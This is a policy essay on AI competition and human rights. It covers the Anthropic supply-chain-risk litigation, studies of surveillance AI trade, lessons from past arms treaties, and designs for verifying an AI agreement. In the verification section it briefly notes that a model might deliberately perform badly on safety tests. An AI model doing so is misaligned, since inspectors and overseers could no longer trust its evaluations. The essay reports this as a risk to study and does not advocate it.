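On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries. The designation required military contractors to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic, whose own contract with the department was worth up to $200 million. The department relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic had to bring two cases:

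- 26 March: Judge Rita Lin, in California, issues a preliminary injunction in Anthropic's favour.
- 8 April: the federal appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the designation under the other statute.
- 27 August: Lin rules for Anthropic on four of its five claims and calls the designation "illegal and baseless".
- 25 September: the appeals court upholds the other designation by two votes to one.
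- 13 October: Anthropic asks for a rehearing, by the same judges or by the full appeals court.
- 18 November: the government urges the full court to refuse, as Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports.

The two courts reached different results partly because Lin examined the government's motives, while the appeals court examined what Anthropic could do. Lin found that the government was retaliating for Anthropic's public defence of its restrictions. An internal memorandum had raised the company's risk level because of its contact with the press. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the appeals court's majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions. But it thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the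 department considered authorised and necessary.

Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued it cannot control its models once they are running in classified settings. This argument answers the fear of sudden interference better than the fear of restrictions built in beforehand. At the May hearing, Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented in September, called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

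The dispute was still unresolved in late November. The September ruling let the department keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but did not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case, because that court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

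The clearest link between conflict and weaker oversight is in the appeals court's April order, quoted in MLex's *Anthropic denied emergency stay of DoD supply chain risk designation* (2026). The judges weighed one company's financial losses against judicial interference in how the department obtained vital AI "during an active military conflict", and sided with the government. War therefore gave the court a reason to defer to the military, though this was a war already under way rather than a race with China.

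The government's own explanation did not depend on a race either. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, the government argued that it distrusted Anthropic and feared that hidden restrictions in its products could endanger soldiers and civilians. Rivalry with China may have made officials less patient with a supplier's conditions, but neither court relied on it in its reasoning. The case shows a government punishing a company for keeping two safeguards, but it does not show that the department carried out the surveillance or killings those safeguards were meant to prevent.

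### Unrest and police purchases in China

The best causal evidence about surveillance comes from China and concerns protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched news reports of local unrest with government contracts from 2013 to 2019. It identified 28,023 contracts between facial-recognition companies and public security bodies such as local police departments. One contract, for a city in Heilongjiang province, required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

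They found that police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. This alone would not prove that unrest caused the increase, since a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for equipment.

To separate the two, Beraja and colleagues used thunder and heavy rain, which can affect whether people gather in the street but otherwise give the police no obvious reason to buy software. They predicted local unrest from local weather and whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China on the same day. The predicted unrest also increased purchases, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest, which suggests that they meant to use the software.

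The purchases appear to have curbed unrest. In weather that normally brought people out to protest, unrest rose about a quarter less in places with one standard deviation more police AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect. The estimate is imprecise, though, and its simplest version meets only a lenient standard of statistical significance.

Police contracts also helped the companies grow. Two years after its first contract from a place with above-average unrest, a company had produced about 49 per cent more software than it otherwise would have. Some of this was for ordinary commercial customers. The companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues' results show that AI contributes to China's stability and that repression contributes to its success in AI, though they do not claim that either is the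 main cause.

Local officials' wish to prevent protests is enough to explain all of this without a foreign rival. The study did not test whether rivalry adds to the demand, so it may still do so. Beijing has made leadership in AI a strategic goal and subsidises AI companies. Competition with the United States could increase those subsidies, but that effect would be indirect, and nobody has measured it.

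### The international trade in surveillance AI

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same four economists then examined where such technology goes (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025). They started with a bibliography by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. They also used software to search company websites and news reports, and people checked each deal it found. They identified 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. Most of the analysis covers the 100 largest economies.

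China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. The average numbers of deals per importing country show a less familiar pattern:

| Supplier | Average deals per mature democracy | Average deals per autocracy or weak democracy |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI as other states, partly because they are richer. China was the supplier in about 9 per cent of the democracies' deals and 26 per cent of the other states' deals.

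Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with 16 other categories of advanced goods to allow for differences in wealth and distance. Relative to those goods, an autocracy or weak democracy was 22 percentage points more likely than a mature democracy to buy surveillance AI from China. The equivalent figure for the United States was close to zero. Chinese foreign aid did not explain the difference. However, China probably sells most of the other goods to nearly every country, which would make a political pattern in those sales hard to detect.

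Autocracies and weak democracies abroad were also 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in a year when their unrest rose by one standard deviation. This estimate is at the edge of conventional statistical significance. Purchases had not been rising beforehand, which supports the view that unrest was the cause. The researchers found no such pattern among mature democracies, in purchases from the United States or in purchases of other advanced goods from China. They did find a similar pattern in purchases of Chinese weapons, so governments under pressure may have been buying several tools of control at once.

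The effects of imported surveillance AI are much less certain. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, election quality declined more in those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during periods of unrest. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the purchases caused the decline, because a government that wants more control may both buy cameras and harass the opposition. Purchases from the United States were associated with a decline of similar size, so the buyer's intentions may matter more than which country sold the technology, although the US estimate is less precise.

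They also report that 1 of 21 countries with above-median purchases during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 with lower purchases. With so few cases, a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about 11 per cent of the time.

The deals are an imperfect measure of repression. They include a German company's security equipment for a bridge and Israeli software that helped Brazilian police pursue drug smugglers. The researchers know the value of only about 5 per cent of the deals, and companies may not announce their most embarrassing sales. The results changed little when the researchers left out American exports, which suggests that unannounced American sales do not explain the results.

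The study comes closest to testing whether a lack of common rules lets abusive tools spread, but it cannot settle the question because no such rules existed during the period. The nearest substitute for them is voluntary restraint by companies. Of the 23 American companies in the data, IBM, Microsoft and Google had banned some or all sales to governments, the police or autocratic regimes, starting with Microsoft in 2018. China's exports already leaned towards autocracies and weak democracies before then, although the pattern was weaker and less certain. American restraint therefore did not create China's share of this market.

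Beraja and colleagues nonetheless want international rules for the trade. They compare lost civil liberties to pollution, a harm that crosses borders through commerce. They suggest modelling the rules on existing ones for dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) and for products of child labour. They add that the rules would need careful design so that countries could credibly commit to enforcing them.

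### Repression with domestic causes

Xinjiang, in north-western China, is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that rivalry causes abuse. In 2019 Human Rights Watch examined an app that police in the region used with a central data system. The system flagged people for investigation for lawful behaviour, such as using a lot of electricity or avoiding their neighbours. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's detention of Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim people in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. The Chinese government rejects this and describes its measures as a response to terrorism and extremism.

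The timing makes rivalry over AI an unlikely cause of the crackdown in Xinjiang. The Chinese government began it in 2014, after a series of deadly attacks, and expanded mass detention in 2017, five years before the United States imposed broad controls on exports of advanced chips to China. The government's motives included fear of separatism and a long-standing wish to control the region's religious and cultural life.

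Friendlier relations did not prevent the repression and may have helped supply the tools for it. An Associated Press investigation in 2025 found that American technology companies had played a large part in designing and building China's surveillance system. American leaders had expected the opposite. President Clinton argued in 2000 that joining the World Trade Organization would gradually move China in the right direction, as Beraja and colleagues recall. Economic cooperation differs from an agreement to restrain AI, but the example shows that a repressive government can benefit from cooperating abroad while continuing its repression at home.

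Defenders of the rights claim can reply that rivalry can worsen repression without starting it. A government that feels threatened from abroad can more easily present its critics as foreign agents, and its rivals may overlook abuses by allies they need. Both arguments are reasonable, and if either is right, abuses should increase as rivalry grows. A proper test would compare otherwise similar states, or the same state over time, under different levels of rivalry, but none of the evidence on surveillance purchases makes this comparison.

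The causal evidence is strongest for the spread of surveillance technology, but it identifies domestic unrest as a cause, not rivalry or the absence of common rules. For military and security uses, there are examples, some very serious, but war or a dispute over authority explains them at least as much as competition between the major AI powers does. For weaker legal safeguards, there are only policies that policymakers justified partly by citing competition. There is no causal evidence, and no documented case of someone whose rights were violated as a result of these policies.

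### Export controls without an agreement

A state can try to protect people abroad by refusing to sell the tools of repression. In October 2019 the United States put Hikvision, SenseTime, Megvii and several other Chinese companies on a trade blacklist because of their role in repression in Xinjiang. American suppliers then needed a licence to sell them controlled products. Such a policy doesn't require the consent of the government responsible for the abuse. It can be justified even if the abuse continues, because a state should not let its own companies take part.

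Export controls on advanced chips might slow a Chinese attempt to build ASI but have almost no effect on surveillance abuses in Xinjiang, because China already has a large surveillance industry and facial recognition does not need the chips required to train frontier models. The controls might also increase Chinese distrust and make an agreement on ASI harder to reach. A government that wants both to reduce the abuses and to reach an agreement should therefore distinguish between withholding surveillance equipment from police forces and trying to hold back a rival's whole AI industry.

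American controls also don't restrict Chinese exports. But by the averages in the trade study, autocracies and weak democracies made about three-quarters of their deals with suppliers outside China. Exporters such as the United States, Germany and Israel could restrict a large part of the trade if they acted together. Chinese companies might take over some of the lost business, and a count of deals doesn't measure how dangerous each one was. Still, the figures suggest that cooperation among other exporters could protect people even if China refused to join.

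The rights claim's usual emphasis on cooperation among the major AI powers is too narrow for surveillance. The United States and China together accounted for less than a third of the deals, so an agreement between only those two would leave most of the trade unregulated. A wider agreement on exports would be more useful here than a moratorium on ASI.

### How an agreement could harm rights

Verification could become a form of surveillance. In a 2019 paper on civilisation's vulnerability to new technology, Bostrom imagined a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officials intervene when software detects a dangerous act. He used this to illustrate how much monitoring might be necessary if individuals could easily cause mass destruction. Officials could also use such a system to find dissidents.

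Supporters of a moratorium can answer that inspectors who count chips and measure electricity use in a few very large data centres would learn far less about individuals than a telephone company does. This holds only while dangerous development requires such facilities. Suppose a system takes 100,000 chips to build today and better algorithms cut that number by two-thirds each year. After five years it would take about 400, and inspectors would have to look inside universities and ordinary companies. An agreement could limit the intrusion by specifying what inspectors may collect and requiring states to renew the inspectors' powers regularly. But if those limits stayed in place while the technology became easier to build, verification would become less reliable.

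Cooperation could also concentrate power. If the managers of a single international ASI project abused their position, people would have no competing system to turn to. People who flee a repressive state today can seek refuge in one that opposes it, but they might lose that option if the strongest governments shared control of ASI. A moratorium creates less of this danger because nobody has an ASI to misuse, though governments might exempt their own security agencies from the ban.

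The main reply is that a race also concentrates power, with fewer opportunities to negotiate limits beforehand. A state that won a race to ASI would answer to nobody abroad, while each partner in a joint project could insist on a veto, published rules or outside courts. This is fair, but it depends on who the partners are. Governments may check one another where they disagree and still all oppose an independent press looking into the project. The safeguards would therefore have to include people outside those governments.

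Negotiators may also leave rights protections out of a treaty to win signatures, and the treaty could then help governments violate rights. For example, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, requires states to help one another collect electronic evidence about serious crimes, defined as those that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Some governments impose such sentences for criticism, so human rights groups warned that the treaty could help them pursue journalists and dissidents abroad. Its defenders point out that it contains a human rights clause and allows states to refuse some requests. These protections depend largely on whether the state that receives a request is willing to refuse it.

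An AI agreement could have the same problem if it banned "harmful" uses without defining them. A government might count satire as a threat to public order and ask foreign companies to identify the people who produced it. Precise red lines, such as a ban on AI that launches nuclear weapons without human approval, would be much harder to abuse this way.

Supporters of a narrow agreement argue that a treaty preventing extinction protects the right to life even if it mentions no other right. Requiring China to end censorship before joining would probably prevent any treaty. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which combined security with human rights, is the usual counterexample. The argument for a narrow treaty is convincing as long as omitting other rights does not become a promise to tolerate abuses. States could sign one and still publish evidence of repression, restrict exports of surveillance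 technology and shelter dissidents. They should refuse any clause that would require them to stop.

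## What past treaties suggest about an AI agreement

Past treaties offer some evidence about whether rival powers would sign an AI treaty and keep to it. Governments have tried several times to restrain technologies that endangered people far beyond their borders. None of those technologies closely resembled AI, so the reasons each attempt worked or failed matter more than how many succeeded.

### The Baruch Plan

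In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines to the plants that made material for bombs. The authority would send inspectors into every country. Once its controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. A state that cheated would be punished, and the permanent members of the Security Council could not use their vetoes to avoid it.

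The Soviet Union replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out controls afterwards. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

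The order mattered because it determined which side would be exposed while the agreement was being carried out. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had its bombs, whereas the Soviet plan required the United States to destroy its bombs and trust a closed country not to build any. Stalin already had a bomb project, helped by spies, and may never have intended to accept controls, so it is unclear whether a better offer would have succeeded.

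An AI agreement that preserved an American lead would put China in a similar position. A moratorium that began before anyone had ASI would avoid part of the problem, because neither side would have a monopoly to give up.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, placed much lighter obligations on the strongest powers than on other members. The five states that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any, and gained access to civilian nuclear technology in return.

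The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that Non-Proliferation Treaty members without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to acquire them. Its inspectors compare each state's records with the material they find, seal containers and install cameras. They try to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb (8 kilograms for plutonium) early enough for other governments to react.

For two decades, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly visited sites that states had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly in buildings close to those they had been inspecting. The IAEA then drew up a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and test for traces of undeclared work, but each state decides whether to accept it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also lets members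 leave at three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Even so, only nine states have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. It is hard to know how much of the difference is due to the treaty. Thierer (2023) of the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, observes in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* that nuclear weapons are also extremely expensive to make, and that nobody can separate the effect of cost from that of international efforts. American and Soviet promises to defend their allies probably reduced demand as well.

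### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and possessing biological weapons, but it doesn't provide for inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult that member or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. It set up a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, to develop weapons from diseases such as anthrax and plague, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

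The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, but the Soviet Union did not give up its own programme. Some Soviet officials apparently thought the American programme had continued in secret. In an assurance game, a country holds back only if it believes the other side's restraint is real. A unilateral pause in AI might likewise fail to persuade China to stop.

Thierer cites the Soviet violation, along with others by South Africa and Iraq, as evidence that governments ignore treaties they have signed. The Soviet case is better evidence of what can happen when a treaty gives nobody the right to inspect. Inspections might not have solved the problem, though, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a weapon or a vaccine. States spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It did so partly because it thought inspectors would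 miss weapons and expose commercial and military secrets, and AI inspections would face the same two objections.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Industrial countries first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, then amended the agreement to stop using them by 1996. Poorer countries received extra time, and a fund helped them pay for the change. *Lessons for COP30*, an article from the environmental news site Earth.Org, reports that countries have phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

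Governments report their own production and trade, but scientists can also measure the gases in the air. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

The incentives for the Montreal Protocol were unusually favourable. A small number of companies made most of the CFCs and could sell substitutes instead. Countries that didn't join faced trade restrictions, the kind of penalty Barrett and Dannenberg recommend when the threshold for disaster is unknown. No government expected CFCs to give it power over its rivals.

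### Security and human rights in one text

The Helsinki Final Act is the most relevant case for the rights claim. Thirty-five states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and nearly all of Europe, signed it in August 1975. The Soviet Union wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders. In exchange, Western governments obtained promises to respect human rights and to make it easier for people and information to cross those borders.

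The Helsinki Final Act was a political commitment that no court could enforce. States agreed to give 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. Citizens did most of the monitoring of human rights. Soviet newspapers printed the full text, and in 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov founded a group in Moscow to document violations. The authorities arrested him the following year, and he spent more than nine years in prison, a labour camp and exile. His group disbanded in 1982 after further arrests.

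In the short run, the Helsinki Final Act exposed abuses without stopping them. Some historians believe it helped end communist rule in 1989 by giving dissidents and foreign governments a standard to cite. Others put more weight on economic failure and Mikhail Gorbachev's decision not to use force.

The human rights provisions at least did not prevent progress on security. In 1986 the same 35 states agreed to inspections of their military activities that they could not refuse. A year later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) attributes that agreement partly to new verification methods.

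To repeat the Helsinki bargain, the United States would need to offer something China wanted as much as the Soviet Union wanted its borders recognised. Soviet leaders may also have signed because they expected the human rights promises to have little effect. Chinese leaders have seen what followed, so they might be harder to persuade.

### What statistical studies of treaties found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) offers more systematic evidence than five famous cases, which can support almost any conclusion. It combines existing statistical studies of treaties between more than two countries. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with one of the researchers, the team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine,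 and the final analysis covered 53 treaties.

The studies measured outcomes as different as trade and health. To compare the results, the researchers converted each one into a Z-statistic, which shows how far an estimate is from zero relative to its uncertainty.

Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had, on average, no measurable effect. The worst results were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, associates the convention with worse human rights practices, more child labour and no improvement in health. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, by contrast, was associated with less child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments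 may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that violations will have few consequences.

Among treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties in these fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also seemed to do better, perhaps because each extra participant weakens the text.

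Countries lose more when others break trade agreements than when they break human rights agreements. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*, an article on drug-resistant infections, explains that members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions and so have an interest in one another's compliance. If a country raises its tariffs unlawfully, its partners lose sales and can retaliate, but they lose little if it imprisons journalists. The article puts disarmament closer to trade because every state has an interest in the others' compliance, which is why disarmament treaties need independent inspection. States would also have an interest in one another's compliance with an agreement to prevent an AI catastrophe, but not with one against domestic repression.

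The averages can mislead. A very large study of a tiny effect can produce a higher Z-statistic than a small study of a big one. Governments also choose which treaties to join. If governments with worsening records are more eager to sign, for example, a harmless treaty will look harmful. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, call this selection bias a "very real problem", though they maintain that treaties can still constrain the states that join them.

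An average can also hide a success such as the Montreal Protocol. Roughly 250,000 treaties exist, and Earth.Org mistakenly gives that figure as the number the researchers studied. The researchers excluded treaties between only two countries, which left out many of the main Cold War arms agreements and would also leave out an AI treaty between the United States and China.

### How AI compares

The table compares AI with three of the earlier technologies.

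| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible facilities | Mostly, though some are hidden | Rarely | Yes, and the gases are detectable | Large data centres are, research is not |
| Few suppliers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes for advanced chips |
| Military value | Very high | Doubtful for most states | None | Possibly decisive |
| Main owners | Governments | Governments | Companies | Companies |
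| Ease of copying | Very hard | Easy once someone has the organism | Moderate | Very easy once someone has the model |

Training a frontier model is like building a nuclear weapon in that it requires rare equipment at large sites. But anyone who obtains the trained model can copy it, much as a microbe can be grown from a sample. An agreement would therefore have to take effect before training, or at least keep others from obtaining the trained model.

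Private ownership makes an AI treaty harder to carry out in some ways. A government that signs one must pass laws to bind its companies, as governments did for CFCs. Chemical companies could sell other products in place of CFCs, but a company that has promised its investors superintelligence may have no comparable substitute.

The largest difference between AI chips and nuclear technology is that the chips have so many legitimate uses. An inspector who finds highly enriched uranium in an undeclared building has good reason to be alarmed, but a hall full of chips could be used to design medicines or to train a forbidden system. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the IAEA's methods for ideas that AI inspectors could use. Counting equipment is the easiest part to copy, but inspectors would also need to know what the chips were being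 used for.

### What inspectors could check

Harack and colleagues examined several kinds of agreement and judged whether each state could tell if the others were complying:

| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or AI chips | Yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common project | Yes | Yes |
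| Detect and respond to emergencies in AI computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The fourth of these rows covers most proposals for a moratorium. The difficulty is that a state must prove that it followed the rules without giving its rival access to military or commercial secrets. The proposed solution works like this:

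1. Both states inspect the equipment in each data centre and monitor it for tampering.
2. As the chips work, the equipment produces cryptographic commitments. These are short strings that identify pieces of data without revealing them.
3. The state under inspection later sends the original data to a neutral data centre that both states built and guard. The strings show whether it is the same data.
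4. Programs there test whether the work followed the rules, and release only the result. The inspecting state can keep its tests secret too, so that the other cannot prepare for them.

Inspectors can detect a forbidden project without testing every computing job. Suppose the project requires 300 jobs and inspectors test a random 1 per cent of all jobs. The chance that they miss the project is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. This assumes that the records include every job and that inspectors can recognise a forbidden job when they test it.

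Some of the technology already exists. Advanced Nvidia chips support confidential computing, which lets people run an agreed program on private data and see only the answer. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined used such methods while keeping their data from one another. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because it was not designed to withstand an attack by the United States or China.

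An alternative is to put recording devices in a data centre's network equipment. Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers might build and install such devices within months, while new features inside the chips would take years to spread. But they acknowledge that much is still unknown about the cost and difficulty of using network devices at scale.

They deliberately chose assumptions that make verification harder: that developers could train large models across many small data centres, that algorithms would improve quickly and that armed forces would use AI for secret work. Their conclusion that verification is possible is therefore stronger than if they had assumed that every project needs a single giant building. But it is still an engineering judgement, and nobody has built such a verification system between hostile states.

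Undeclared data centres are the most obvious gap in verifying an AI agreement. Satellites, electricity use, chip sales and spies could reveal many of them, but Iraq's hidden nuclear programme shows the danger of inspecting only what a state declares. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) groups more than 20 verification mechanisms into six layers, partly to avoid depending on any single method. It also warns that a system is only as strong as its weakest part. The best consumer graphics chips are another gap, since they are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips and far more widely owned.

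Inspectors could also verify compliance with a rule that does not ensure safety. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training computation in place of a direct safety test, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to define one. Better algorithms could make projects within such a limit as dangerous as those it prohibits. Testing the finished models would help, but a model might deliberately perform badly on the tests.

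A verification system that needs five years of work would also come too late if ASI arrived in two. Governments could start with staff interviews and visits by human inspectors, which are quicker to arrange but less reliable. Roussel and colleagues' model suggests that only a badly frightened government would accept checks that weak.

Even if governments can reliably detect violations, they still have to decide how to respond. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists responses to violations among the subjects that still need research. Making a bomb from diverted nuclear material takes time, which gives other governments a chance to act, but a state that left an AI agreement could start using its existing data centres for prohibited work almost immediately. Negotiators could lengthen the warning time by placing essential equipment, such as a system that licenses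 chips to run, outside the control of any one state.

### A framework convention with protocols

One proposed design copies the structure behind the Montreal Protocol. States had first adopted a general convention on the ozone layer in 1985, then added specific limits two years later. Similarly, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes a treaty that sets out shared aims and a procedure for adding detailed agreements, called protocols. Its first protocol would deal with public safety and divide AI into four levels:

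- Low-risk AI needs no internationally coordinated rules.
- Higher-risk AI needs a licence based on common safety standards.
- Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run very high-risk AI.
- Nobody may develop AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until there are sufficient safety measures.

A council would make political decisions, a scientific commission would advise it, an agency would monitor compliance and another body would settle disputes. A small group of states could start the protocol, but it would eventually have to apply everywhere. Other protocols could share AI's economic benefits, which would give poorer countries a reason to join, as the ozone fund did.

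This design lets states start with what they can agree on and tighten the rules as they learn more. It also fits the finding that small negotiating groups tend to produce more effective treaties. But a small group negotiating an AI safety protocol would have to include both the United States and China, because excluding either would leave much of the danger unregulated.

The main weakness of starting with a general convention and adding protocols later is that it can be slow. Binding limits under the ozone agreements came into force four years after the first convention. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention was adopted in 2003. According to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, its members adopted a protocol on illegal trade in 2012, which came into force only in 2018. A 15-year gap could make an AI protocol useless. Governments might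 also sign the general convention, claim to have acted and never agree on limits.

The four levels would also be hard to apply. Someone would have to decide when a system moves from "very high" to "extreme" risk, and every state with a promising project would have a reason to argue for the lower level. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which studies earlier security agreements for lessons about AI, does not settle how to balance the interests of the leading AI states with representation for everyone else.

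Separate protocols are also better suited to preventing catastrophe than to protecting human rights, because a government could join the one on safety and ignore the one on surveillance. At Helsinki, Western governments avoided this problem by putting security and human rights in the same text, but they had to accept promises they could not enforce.

### A joint American and Chinese laboratory

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, think a halt would require states to give up too much. States save money for other purposes when they limit nuclear weapons, but if they gave up advanced AI, they would also lose its benefits. Goldstein and Salib think the United States and China would do better to obtain advanced AI at the same time, so that neither could dominate the other.

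A state can copy a model for its rival at almost no cost, but it could share an inferior version and secretly keep the best. Goldstein and Salib propose merging a leading laboratory from each country and giving the merged laboratory more money, talent and computing power than any competitor. As long as it remained the best in the world, access to its models would assure each government that it had not fallen behind. The laboratory would produce separate American and Chinese versions of each model, and each country would get roughly half the computing power for running them. Without a rival to beat, the laboratory could also spend more time on safety.

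States already know how to run joint projects. Harack and colleagues rate pooling resources as highly verifiable today, and cite the European Coal and Steel Community, which placed industries essential to war under shared control after 1945. But partners can verify what happens inside a joint laboratory more easily than what happens outside it. Each government would know everything the laboratory had discovered and could use it in a secret project. That project would need far fewer resources than one built from scratch, because it would start from the best model in the world.

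A small secret lead might not matter much, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to doubt that reaching advanced AI first brings dominance. It would matter a great deal if AI could rapidly improve itself. The joint laboratory would then still require inspections of both countries' other data centres, and those inspections are the hardest part of a moratorium.

Dividing computing power equally would also require a large concession from whichever country had more. If the United States had ten units and China had one, an equal split would give each 5.5, and the United States would lose 45 per cent of its capacity. Congress seems very unlikely to agree to this while the United States restricts chip sales to China to preserve its lead.

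The laboratory would do nothing to stop repression and could assist it. Goldstein and Salib want each country to have a version of the model that suits its political context and values. For China, that could mean giving the world's best AI to a government that would use it for censorship and surveillance. The United States would then have helped build the tool, and that would be harder to defend than failing to prevent its use.

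### The R Street objection

Thierer thinks global control of AI is both unwise and unlikely to work, whichever institution runs it. He argues that governments will not give up abilities that their adversaries are developing, and that many are spending heavily on more computing power. He points out that more than 30 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, refused to join the 1997 treaty banning landmines. A state that stopped developing AI while others continued might face a risk of defeat in place of the risk from AI.

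He also argues that AI is harder to control than earlier weapons. Its essential ingredient is code, researchers can do some of their work on ordinary computers, and developers can move to countries with looser rules. Effective control would therefore require mass surveillance, which could lead to the totalitarian government that people fear from AI itself. He would rely instead on constant communication between governments, companies and scientists, informal standards, and agreements among small groups of states. Meanwhile, he thinks the United States should match the capabilities of its adversaries.

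Harack and colleagues do not address Thierer, but their work answers much of the argument about code. Code runs on physical chips, and the most powerful systems need a great many of them. Government spending on computing power shows how much states want AI, but it also puts more of the work in facilities that others can find. Inspecting data centres is far less intrusive than watching every scientist, at least until dangerous work becomes possible on ordinary computers.

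His historical evidence is also one-sided. The Soviet biological programme shows that a ban without inspection can fail, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that an imperfect ban can still be useful. If 20 states would have nuclear weapons without a treaty, one with a few violators may be a success. This is less reassuring for ASI, because a single violator might cause a catastrophe or dominate everyone else.

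*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows that cooperation might be unnecessary if the United States kept its lead through strong export controls and very strong protection of its models. This strategy would reduce the danger from China, but not the danger that an American company loses control of its own system.

Thierer's strongest point concerns states' willingness to agree, which better inspection cannot create. Enforcement is almost as difficult. The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea, but the United States and China could each veto sanctions against themselves. The main penalty for breaking an AI agreement would therefore be that the other side resumes racing once it detects the breach, as in Abraham and colleagues' model.

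## What governments have agreed on AI since 2023

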